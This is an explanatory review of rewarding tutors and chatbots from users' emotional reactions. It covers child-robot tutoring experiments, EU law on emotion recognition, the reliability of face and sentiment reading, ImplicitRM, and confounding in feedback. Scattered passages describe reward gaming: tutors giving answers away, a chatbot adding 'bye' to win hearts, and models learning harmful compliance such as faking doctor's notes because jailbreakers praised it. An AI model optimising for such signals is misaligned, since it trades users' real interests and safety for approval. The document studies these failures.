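Each time the child finished a task or ran out of time, the robot chose a reaction. It distinguished 24 states, which combined three levels of valence, two levels of engagement, whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds, and whether the last answer was right. It had seven possible actions. Six combined a positive, neutral or negative mood with high or low engagement, and the seventh was to do nothing. At the cheerful end, the robot acted excited and said, "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!" At the other end, it yawned and said it was tired. The reward was:

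r = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first part converts valence to a scale from 0 to 100. If a child's valence is 50, which converts to 75, and her engagement is 80, the robot's reward is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 80 = 78. If her expression is neutral and her engagement is the same, the reward is 68. The state includes whether her answer was right, but the reward doesn't depend on it, so the robot would get the same 78 whether or not she had learned the Spanish word for "monkey".

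The robot learned with SARSA, a close relative of the Q-learning that Jaques and colleagues used for their chatbots. It keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after every action it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the robot takes there, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. The learning rate α controls the size of the adjustment and fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over seven sessions. To find out which actions worked, the robot acted at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% after that.

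Every robot began by mirroring the child's mood, but favored negative reactions when the child was wrong or not paying attention. It then learned a separate table for each child in half of the group and kept the starting table for the others.

The final comparison includes only 18 of the 34 children, nine in each group. The researchers excluded seven children who had completed fewer than three sessions and another nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions.

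Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the personalized robot and fell by 18 with the non-personalized one. The difference between these changes is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but each change has a standard error of 6, so the rise of 7 could easily be chance, while the fall of 18 probably isn't. Personalization may have done more to keep children from tiring of the robot than to make them happier. The groups' valence did not differ significantly in the last session.

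The researchers also hoped to raise engagement, which makes up 60% of the reward. They compared the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's gestures and found that only the yawn changed engagement significantly, by lowering it. The yawn also raised valence, perhaps because a yawning robot is funny. One point of engagement counts as much as three points of valence in the formula, so a yawn that amused a child could still reduce the robot's reward.

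The children learned some Spanish, mostly the words the game repeated most often, but Gordon and colleagues do not compare word learning between the two groups. The experiment is evidence that a robot can learn to influence children's expressions, but it does not show whether that helped them learn. The robot also never saw a child in a lasting bad mood, so it could not learn how to respond to one.

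### Adding learning to the reward

Three years later, another team from the same MIT group included learning in the reward. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, had Tega tell stories from a library of 81 picture books to children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English. The robot asked questions during each story, and then the child retold it. Each child met the robot once a week for six to eight sessions.

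This robot learned which stories to choose. Each sentence in a story counted as one of six actions, depending on whether it contained a word new to the child and whether its grammar was below, at or above the child's level. The 20 states combined five ways the child could respond to the robot's questions, from silence to a longer unprompted answer, with four levels of facial arousal. Arousal is how activated a person is, and it does not distinguish a delighted child from an upset one. Since children's faces vary in how much they move, the team set the four levels separately for each child.

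The reward was half engagement and half learning:

r = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

If n is the arousal level from 1 to 4, engagement was 25 × n when the child answered the robot's question and 25 × (n − 5) when she did not. An answer therefore always earned between 25 and 100, and silence between −100 and −25. The learning score came from the child's retelling:

- −100 if she repeated no phrase from the story
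- 0 if she repeated a phrase with familiar words and easy grammar
- 50 if the phrase had either a new word or grammar at or above her level
- 100 if it had both.

Suppose a child with a very lively face answers the question but repeats nothing from the story. The robot's reward is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. Another child hardly moves her face but answers the question, then repeats a phrase with a new word and difficult grammar. For her, the robot's reward is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 100 = 62.5. The team included engagement in the reward to keep the robot from always choosing the most difficult stories in pursuit of learning.

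The experiment lasted three months and included 67 children from 12 classrooms. 22 had the personalized robot, 22 had a robot with a fixed curriculum, and 23 only took the tests. In the tests before and after, the children heard 25 rare words, such as "donned" and "clamor", and picked the matching picture out of four, so a child who guessed would get 75% wrong on average.

| Group | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
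|---|---|---|
| No robot | 79% | 75% |
| Robot with a fixed curriculum | 75% | 61% |
| Personalized robot | 74% | 51% |

The 10-point difference between the two robots is two or three words out of 25. It is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the evidence for a difference between having a robot and having none is much stronger.

The personalized group also seemed more engaged. These children had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal measured with wristbands, and they leaned toward the robot more often, though they also leaned back more often. The difference in skin conductance was already there when the robot greeted them, before that day's story, so it may partly reflect anticipation or differences between the groups.

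These are the best results for a tutor that learns from emotion, but it isn't clear that emotion was responsible. Park and colleagues did not test a robot that learned from the retellings alone. Both robots told the stories in the books containing the target words, but the personalized robot could choose among three levels of difficulty for each book, while the other followed a set order. Matching stories to a child's vocabulary might help even without information about the child's face. The personalized robot's learning was also far from complete, because it had tried each combination of state and action fewer than four times on average.

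Developers can also decide in advance how much each emotion is worth. *SensEmo* (Choksi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used smartwatches to classify students as bored, satisfied, curious or confused, then recommended that the teacher change the pace or simplify the material. To steer students toward curiosity and satisfaction, the researchers weighted satisfaction at 0.45, curiosity at 0.35, and boredom and confusion at 0.1 each. These weights determine how much future reward counts in each state. When students are confused, the preferred response is to simplify the material.

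In an online trial, 11 graduate students using the system scored 40% higher on a quiz than 11 others, but the trial doesn't show whether the chosen weights mattered or whether any adjustment of the pace would have helped as much. In a classroom trial with ten students, both quiz scores and confusion were higher in the session that used the system. The researchers suggest the confusion might be a sign of active learning. That would fit other evidence that confusion can help, but it is hard to reconcile with ranking confusion no higher than boredom. The trial had no separate control group, and the two sessions may have differed in other ways.

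### Scoring the teaching instead of the mood

Several recent projects reward tutors without measuring emotion. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a language-model tutor talks to a simulated student who takes a test before and after the lesson. The tutor is rewarded only at the end, based on the student's improvement, so it gets no reward for individual messages that please the student. Real students rarely take tests before and after every conversation. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a system meant to increase knowledge and engagement. Neither could be observed directly, so the reward combined a student's success on retrying a question with her performance in the rest of the session.

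Engagement can also affect the value of future learning without being a reward itself. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) does this by changing the formula for Q:

Q(s, a) = r + p × (expected Q at the next step)

Here p is the estimated probability that the learner stays engaged, and it replaces the usual fixed discount factor γ. If every lesson earns a reward r of 1, the expected total is 10 when p is always 0.9, but only 5 when p is always 0.8. The tutor therefore benefits from keeping the learner engaged. But if the lessons teach nothing, r is 0 and so is the total, however long the learner stays.

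A tutor rewarded for students' success on their next attempt could learn to give answers away, as could a tutor rewarded for students' good moods. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) examined how students used feedback from two AI tutors. When the feedback gave away the answer, students scored higher on applying it correctly, averaging 67.8% against 50.9% for one tutor and 79.4% against 53.0% for the other.

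Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, tried to avoid such problems by scoring many features of a conversation. They worked with Futurewhiz, a Dutch tutoring company, and tested their system on real high-school students in March and April 2026. The system uses a small separate network, the router, to pick one of 20 sets of instructions for the tutor based on the subject and topic, rather than retraining the language model. One set, Coach, tells the tutor to be warm and guide the student step by step. Another, Feynman, has the student explain the topic to the tutor, and a third forbids emotion and encouragement.

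After each conversation, GPT-5 mini reads the transcript and answers 14 yes-or-no questions about it. The instructions tell it not to infer emotions that the student has not explicitly expressed. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers. To set the weights, the researchers had experts score 138 conversations and calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the scores. Some examples are:

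| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| The student reflects on mistakes or corrects them | 0.436 |
| The student's answers are mostly correct | 0.387 |
| The tutor gives gradual help suited to the student | 0.341 |
| The student shows understanding | 0.150 |
| The student expresses positivity at least twice | 0.008 |
| The student shows curiosity | −0.161 |

The researchers give two reasons for using features instead of one overall grade. A language model's grade can vary a lot, and a system in training can learn to game it. Students also often skip the exercises after a conversation, so there may be no result to learn from. The researchers instead use features that anyone can check in the transcript, weighted by their agreement with experts. The reward is still a single number, but developers can see which features raised it.

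The weight for positivity is especially relevant to sentiment rewards. Positivity, which includes thank-yous and emojis, had almost no correlation with experts' judgments of how well a session went. With 138 conversations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.17, which is still weak. The negative weight for curiosity is more worrying. It may be negative because students ask "why" more often when they are lost, but it slightly lowers the router's reward whenever a student becomes curious, which few teachers would want.

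The features also depend partly on the student. In simulations, conversations with motivated students scored 0.733 on average and those with unmotivated students 0.544, across all the tutoring methods tested. Chang and colleagues found that real conversations that led to exercises scored higher than those that did not (0.599 against 0.560). This could be because good tutoring encourages practice, or because motivated students both answer more questions and practice more.

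The live test covered 656 conversations with 359 students. The researchers randomly assigned each student to the router or to the company's usual instructions. The router used its top choice 80% of the time. The rest of the time, it sampled from all the options according to their estimated probabilities, to keep gathering varied data.

| Instructions for the tutor | Conversations followed by exercises | Correct answers in the exercises |
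|---|---|---|
| The company's usual ones | 19.6% | 71.4% |
| The router's top choice | 19.1% | 75.3% |
| Sampled by the router | 28.1% | 64.3% |

The jump to 28.1% is not statistically significant, and it comes from a small share of the conversations. The students in that group also got the fewest exercises right, although the differences in accuracy could also be due to chance. The router had clearly beaten the usual instructions in simulation, but over the whole test it did no better than they did, even on its own score (0.565 against 0.569).

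In simulation, the router often selected Feynman, but in the live test with real students it learned to select Coach more, which averaged 0.622 against 0.558 for Feynman. The simulated students were apparently more willing to explain things than real teenagers are.

### What EU law allows

A school in the European Union could not use a tutor like Gordon's robot. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law's stated reasons are doubts about whether these systems work and the weak position of students and employees, who can't easily refuse.

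The article does not mention how a system infers emotions, but the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behavior. This includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not written text. A school's tutor may therefore score the words "ugh, I hate this" for sentiment, but it may not infer frustration from how hard or fast the student typed them. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could interpret the article differently. Other rules, including data protection law, still apply to the text.

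Under the guidelines, software may detect that a student is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. Schools may not measure students' interest or attention from biometric data, and they can't use the medical exception to monitor motivation or satisfaction with learning. Someone may use an emotion-reading language app at home on her own initiative, but a school may not require it.

In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as exam-monitoring software that also detects anxiety. It also reports that the Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering online and distance learning.

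The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the emotion rule unchanged. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. It also postpones many obligations for high-risk AI systems. Emotion recognition from biometric data counts as high-risk where the law does not ban it, as with the app at home. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for this group of high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027.

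## Whether expressions can be read, and whose are counted

The EU's ban is based partly on doubts that software can recognize emotions at all. The same doubts apply to the first premise, that software can read a reaction correctly.

### How software scores a sentence

A sentiment classifier learns from texts that people have labeled. It turns a new text into numbers and computes a probability for each label. For "ugh, I hate this", it might give 2% for positive, 13% for neutral and 85% for negative. A developer can use the most likely label, or subtract the probability of negative from the probability of positive, which here gives 0.02 − 0.85 = −0.83.

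A language model can do the same job from written instructions. Nam and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, a description of each level on their five-point scale and asked it to choose a level and explain why in two lines. The descriptions mention strong adjectives, emojis and sarcasm.

Both kinds of program rely on what words usually express, but some messages use them differently. After an assistant deletes a file, a user may sarcastically write "Great job", which a program that reads only the message will probably score as praise. Very short messages can also be ambiguous. "No" can reject a reply, or it can answer the assistant's question about whether to keep the old version. A program that also reads the assistant's reply has a chance of interpreting such messages correctly.

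Other errors depend on who is writing. Many British speakers use "not bad at all" as warm praise, but a classifier trained mostly on other people's English may rate it as lukewarm. Someone writing in a second language may write "This is wrong. Do it again" because she doesn't know a softer phrase. A programmer who swears often may write "wtf, it works", while a very polite one may express serious dissatisfaction as "Would you mind having another look?" The classifier would need data on how each person normally writes to score these messages correctly.

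Random errors largely cancel out over a million labels, but errors tied to how someone writes do not. If a classifier always scores messages from blunt second-language writers too low, good replies to them will also get low rewards. Nam and colleagues had messages in other languages translated before people checked the labels, and they don't report accuracy for each group of writers.

### What a face reveals

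Software that reads faces typically starts by detecting facial movements. Psychologists number these movements in the Facial Action Coding System, where 4 is a lowered brow and 12 is a raised lip corner. The software then converts combinations of movements into an emotion or a valence score. For example, it counts raised cheeks with raised lip corners as happiness.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for both steps. When people pose facing the camera in good light, software agrees with trained human coders more than 90% of the time. On everyday images, accuracy in a 2017 competition fell below 83%, and F1, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.65. F1 combines the share of detected movements that are real with the share of real movements that the software detects. Because most movements are absent from most images,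 a program can get high accuracy by reporting nothing, but it can't get a high F1 that way.

Inferring emotion from facial movement is even less reliable. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% across individual emotions. So the absence of a scowl is poor evidence that someone isn't angry.

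How reliably a scowl indicates anger depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry, which most studies don't report. Suppose a student is angry 10% of the time and scowls for 22% of that time. If she scowls for 1% of the rest of the time, she is angry during 71% of her scowls. If she also scowls when she concentrates, raising the 1% to 5%, she is angry during only 33% of them.

Smiles don't reliably show happiness either. In one study of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 produced the smile with raised cheeks that many people take as a sign of real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In another experiment, preschool children who opened a beautifully wrapped present and found something like broken sunglasses still smiled at the adult who had given it to them. Gordon's robot, which played with children of that age, was programmed to treat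 a smile as a sign that its behavior was working. Its software also ignored the children's voices, although children filmed at home in situations likely to make them angry raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time.

Valence may be easier to judge than specific emotions. In several small, remote societies, people could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but could not reliably judge arousal. This supports the approach of Gordon's robot, which scored valence, more than that of Park's, which scored facial arousal. But observers can agree on how a face looks and still be wrong about how the person feels. Barrett and colleagues note that "accuracy" in this research usually means agreement with somebody's judgment, because no bodily measurement reliably identifies an emotion.

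Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mapping the Passions* that this debate has focused too narrowly on six emotions, and they propose a map with many more dimensions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) supports this approach. It analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished what people felt. By contrast, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had even moderately consistent expressions.

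These findings are compatible because facial expressions can be informative across thousands of videos and still be poor evidence about one student at one moment. A weak signal might be enough for training, which also averages over many moments, but only if the errors are mostly random. If a student scowls whenever she concentrates, averaging won't remove the error because it is the same every time.

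### How well a language model reads programmers

Written messages avoid the problem of detecting movements, and Google's study gives some idea of how accurately a language model can classify them. Two of the researchers read samples of 50 messages from each category, together with the surrounding conversation, and judged whether the programmer was satisfied. Their agreement was good (kappa = 0.72). Gemini's labels matched their final judgment in 75% of cases. Gemini was given only the message, so missing context probably explains some of the mismatches.

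| Gemini's label | Share of all turns | Labels that matched the human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | about 7% | 85% |
| Positive | about 1% | 69% |
| Neutral | about 75% | 75% |

The remaining 17% of turns are opening messages, which have no earlier reply to react to. If the percentages in the last column apply to Gemini's own categories, as the sampling suggests, 15% of its negative labels were wrong. These errors make up about 1% of all turns, as many as it labeled positive. A quarter of the "neutral" messages would contain approval or disapproval that Gemini missed, or about 19% of all turns, more than twice the 8% in which it found any. With samples of 50, the true figure could be from about 10% to 28%, but even at 10%, Gemini would have missed at least as much feedback as it found.

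The evidence from users' behavior is weaker. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a non-neutral sentiment score, and the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.5. Users' average sentiment over four weeks had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether they used the assistant in the next four, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back.

Nam and colleagues recommend using sentiment to find conversations worth studying, rather than as a complete measure of satisfaction. It suits that purpose because it flagged more than 13 times as many turns as users had rated, and researchers can dismiss conversations that were wrongly flagged. They also suggest using it to select training data, where a wrong label would affect the model unless someone checked it.

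Newer models are probably better at this than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but in the test by Saito and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was only moderately better than random guessing at finding messages where the user was dissatisfied.

### Swear words on a dashboard

Some coding assistants use a much simpler method. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published code from its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the program searches users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". If it finds one, it appears to record that the user expressed negativity.

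Tangermann reports in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* that the list also includes "wtf". A programmer's question "wtf is a closure?" would therefore count as negative, while the student's "ugh, I hate this" contains none of the reported phrases.

The documented purpose is product statistics. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic puts the results on a dashboard and uses them as one sign of whether people are having a good experience. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the code, told Scientific American that the signal doesn't change the model's responses. He thinks it shows whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. Cherny didn't address training in his comment, and examining a program that runs on users' computers isn't enough to learn everything the company does with the records afterward.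 Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a signal collected for one purpose can later be used for another.

A crude word list may be good enough for a dashboard. People who swear out of habit add roughly the same amount to the count every week, so a sudden jump after a new release probably reflects a real change. In training, however, each wrong label rewards or penalizes a particular reply, even when the weekly total is stable.

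The leaked code also contained a feature for Anthropic's own staff. According to Tangermann, a developer found that when an employee seems frustrated, the program asks whether they want to share the conversation. This is a sensible use of an unreliable detector because the employee can say whether anything went wrong and explain what it was.

### Why silence is not a complaint

Reading expressions perfectly would still not test the second premise, which concerns people who express nothing. Google's sample included only programmers who had made more than ten requests, about the median number, so it left out people who tried the assistant a few times and gave up. A third of the conversations had no second message and therefore no sentiment score. That third would include programmers who got a perfect answer as well as those who closed the chat in disgust.

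Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as a product:

observed reaction = liked the reply × was inclined to react

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a reaction requires both to be 1. In the paper's example, people often copy a good answer to a factual question because they need the text elsewhere, but they rarely copy part of a friendly conversation, however much they enjoy it.

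A reward model trained to predict reactions, like the one Meta trained on hearts, learns the chance that a user likes a reply multiplied by the chance that a user who likes it reacts. Suppose 90% of users like a factual answer and one in 1,000 of those sends a heart. The predicted chance of a heart is 0.0009. If 60% like a reply in a casual chat and one in 200 of those sends a heart, the predicted chance is 0.003. The chat reply gets more than three times the reward, although a smaller share of users like it.

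When users react to some kinds of request more than others, the damage is limited because training mostly compares replies to the same request. If users rarely send hearts for any factual answer, all such answers score low, but the best one can still score highest among them. The serious errors occur when something in the reply makes users more likely to react without making the reply better, as the word "bye" did for Meta's chatbot.

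### Estimating who was silently satisfied

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to separate the two factors. It divides interactions into four groups:

| | User liked the reply | User disliked the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to react | Copies it | Does not copy it |
| Not inclined to react | Does not copy it | Does not copy it |

The records identify only the people who copied. The other three groups look identical, so the method estimates how likely each uncopied reply is to belong to each of them. Let p be the estimated chance that the user liked the reply, and t the estimated chance that the user was inclined to react. Leaving out a tiny constant that stabilizes the calculation, the chance that a user who copied nothing still liked the reply is:

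P(liked | not copied) = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user liked a reply (p = 0.6), but the user doesn't copy it. If the reply answers a factual question and t is 0.8, that chance falls to 23%. If it is part of a casual chat and t is 0.05, the chance falls only to 59%, because users rarely copy such replies even when they like them.

ImplicitRM uses this probability as the label. The uncopied chat reply counts as 59% good and 41% bad, while a copied reply counts as entirely good. The reward model learns to predict these labels, and a second small network learns t in a similar way. As both improve, the method recalculates the labels. It aims to find the values of p and t that make the observed pattern of copying most probable.

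Real records don't show who was silently satisfied, so the researchers simulated the reactions. They took three public datasets with quality or safety ratings, treated replies rated above the middle as liked, and hid some of the likes. They measured how well each reward model predicted the original ratings using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for those no better than always guessing the average.

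| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. The benefit was greatest when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when 10% of liked replies drew a reaction and 0.10 when 90% did. The experiments did not cover rates below 10%, and hearts in Meta's chatbot were far rarer.

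They also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of safe replies was 84% with the simplest reward model and 93% with ImplicitRM. In this simulation, a safe refusal counts as a reply that the user liked. Real reactions might not reward refusals in the same way, since Meta's users rarely sent hearts for them.

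The records show only how often people copy a reply, which is the share of users who like it (p) times the share inclined to copy (t), so they can't separate the two. The chance of a copy is 9% whether 90% of users like the reply and 10% are inclined to copy, or 10% like it and 90% are inclined to copy. The paper proves that its objective is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but the proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are already right. The simulation doesn't resolve this problem, because it made the chance of a reaction depend only on whether the reply was good. It treated factual questions and casual chats alike, which left out the difference that motivated the method.

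ImplicitRM relies on two further assumptions. The first is that every reaction means approval, though the researchers acknowledge that people sometimes click by mistake. The second is that, for a given request and reply, a user's readiness to react does not depend on whether the user liked the reply.

### When a few people decide the reward

ImplicitRM estimates t from the request and the reply, without any information about the user. It can therefore account for some replies drawing more reactions than others, but not for some people reacting more than others.

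Suppose 1,000 people each see a chatty and a concise reply to the same request, and send hearts only for the kind they like:

| Preferred reply | Users | Share who send a heart | Hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Concise | 900 | 1% | 9 |

The chatty reply earns an average reward of 0.020 and the concise one 0.009. Training then makes the assistant chattier, although 90% of its users prefer concise replies. Collecting more data does not help, because the ratio between the two rewards would be the same with a million users.

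A developer who knew each group's reaction rate could divide the group's hearts by it. The chatty reply would get 20 / 0.2 = 100 and the concise one 9 / 0.01 = 900, which matches what users want. This is called inverse propensity weighting, and Wang and colleagues tested a version of it among other methods. But each heart for the concise reply now counts as 100 people, so three more or fewer hearts would change the total by 300. The method also can't account for any users who never react, because they leave no hearts to reweight.

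## What the feeling is about

Even if software read every message correctly and all users reacted equally often, a developer would still need to know what each user was reacting to. The third premise is that it was the latest reply. "Ugh, I hate this" and "yes, perfect!" can each have at least six causes:

| Cause | Frustrated user | Delighted user |
|---|---|---|
| The latest reply | The assistant deleted a file | The assistant found the bug |
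| An earlier reply | Three wrong fixes came before this correct one | Advice from an hour ago has just worked |
| The task | Algebra is hard | Planning a holiday is fun |
| The software | The app lost a draft | The new version is faster |
| The user's day | She missed her train | She got the job |
| A refusal | The assistant rightly refused to fake a doctor's note | The assistant gave in and wrote one |

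A signal that ignores context gives every case in a column the same score. In the four middle rows, the latest reply gets credit or blame for a feeling it didn't cause. In the last row, the reply did cause the feeling, but training on that feeling would teach the assistant to fake doctors' notes.

Users themselves mention several of these causes. Software engineers in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025) complained of wrong answers that persisted after they rephrased the question or corrected the model, and of models that apologized at every correction. They also blamed technical limits, such as how much text a model can process at once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, collected 170 answers about frustrations, which included complaints about censorship, invented facts and lost context.

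Often the user and the model share the blame. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* and found friction in 49.7% of them. They define friction as anything that slows the user's progress, so it doesn't always involve frustration. A language model attributed 38.6% of the cases to the AI and 19.4% to the user, usually because the request was vague. It attributed the other 42.0% to both, typically when the AI misread a vague request.

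*Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward that ignores this division. A reply gets a negative score if the user's next message tries to fix it and a positive score if the user moves on to a further question. A model trained this way would be fully penalized for corrections that result from vague requests. That might teach it to ask what the user means, but only if asking weren't also penalized.

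### A better reply with a worse score

When causes other than the reply are unevenly distributed, a context-free reward can prefer the wrong replies. Suppose an assistant answers some requests quickly and others with more care, and users are frustrated this often:

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful replies | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Quick replies | 50% | 10% | 18% |

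Careful replies are better for both kinds of task. But 80% of them go to hard tasks, so their overall rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. Quick replies go to easy tasks 80% of the time, so their overall rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

A reward that only counts frustrated messages would therefore favor quick replies. If the assistant had been giving equal numbers of quick and careful replies, half of its tasks would be hard and 25.5% of its users would be frustrated. Training meant to reduce frustration would raise that figure to 30% if it switched the assistant entirely to quick replies. Switching entirely to careful replies would lower it to 22.5%.

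### When knowing the request is enough

A reward model that also receives the request can avoid this mistake. It can learn that, among people with hard tasks, careful replies frustrate 40% and quick replies frustrate 50%. Training compares replies to the same request, so the difficulty of the task then cancels out.

This works even for causes that nobody recorded, as long as they have nothing to do with which reply the user got. Someone who missed her train may be annoyed by anything, but she is as likely to get a careful reply as a quick one. Her mood adds noise, which averages out over many users.

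Chatbots usually meet this condition because their replies depend only on the text they receive and on chance. If the developer's records contain everything the model received, differences between its replies to the same input are random, as in a randomized experiment. The condition fails if the records leave something out or if users influence the choice of reply. For example, if people press an app's button for quick replies when they are in a hurry, quick replies will go to users who are already impatient.

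In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this randomness to measure how refusals affect users. A model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Using public records of 15 models, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message afterward. In the raw data for Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does, so most of the raw gap came from the requests rather than the refusals. For the original GPT-4, a gap of 17 points remained, so some of its refusals did drive people away.

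The method also needs both refusals and answers to similar requests. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and for nearly half of the risky requests a refusal was more than 90% likely, which left too few answers for a precise comparison. Unrecorded causes are also a problem. In one of the two datasets, users could adjust how random the model's replies were, and the records don't show who did.

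Theorists have stated exactly what a context-free signal takes for granted. In interaction-grounded learning, a program sees only people's reactions and has to infer a hidden reward r, such as whether the user was satisfied. According to *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026), Xie and colleagues began this research in 2021 by assuming that the reaction o depends on the situation x and the reply y only through r:

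o ⊥ (x, y) | r

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "once we know". Under this assumption, satisfied students and satisfied programmers write "ugh" equally often, which is false if algebra makes satisfied students write it more often. Later versions relax this assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction also depend on the reply, but not on the situation. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) lets it depend on the user and the situation, but not directly on the reply. The second paper also points out that a reward with only two levels can't distinguish dissatisfied users from indifferent ones.

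The less strict version could handle the groaning student, since "ugh" may mean one thing during algebra and another after a command to tidy a folder. But the program then has to learn what each reaction means in each situation without being told who was satisfied. Early methods did this by assuming that the program's initial behavior rarely satisfies anyone. That assumption suits a system that starts by guessing, but not a working assistant, which often satisfies people.

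### A refusal that was right

Comparing similar requests can show how a reply affected the user's feelings, but not whether the reply was good. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, compared ways of withholding a full answer and found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its behavior, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. So people's judgments of a refusal are weak evidence of whether the request deserved one.

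A reward model trained on perfect records would correctly learn that people dislike refusals, so developers need a separate judgment of which requests to refuse, as Meta had in its safety reward. Likewise, if hints annoy students more than answers do, developers need a separate judgment of when to give a hint.

Rewarding continued conversation has its own problem with refusals, because it would count a user's persistence as approval. In one group of GPT-3.5 users in Kireyev's data, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

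### What people complain about and praise

Refusals are rare, however, so they probably account for few complaints. Liu and colleagues examined feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. People in WildChat used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes mostly from a website for comparing models, so it contains more tests and poorly defined tasks.

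The researchers first labeled 109 conversations by hand. They marked each user message after the opening one as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and how to correct it, or asking for missing information. Praise was rare, and the researchers agreed well on which messages were positive, negative or neither (kappa = 0.74).

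GPT-4o-mini then labeled the larger collections, but not very accurately. In the hand-labeled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that contained feedback.

To find out what prompts feedback, the researchers compared 1,000 exchanges that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints, and 1,000 picked at random. At most 3% of the replies were refusals, and the share was about the same before praise as before complaints. Most complaints were therefore about something other than a refusal.

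Some complaints seem to have started with a poor request from the user. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints scored 0.23 on a measure of prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat, there was almost no difference.

Praise was the less trustworthy signal. In both collections, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, the requests before praise also had the lowest quality, at 0.18, and many were attempts to jailbreak the model, meaning to get it to break its safety rules. Some users praised harmful replies to encourage more of them. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn from their praise too.

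### Why using the complaint helped only sometimes

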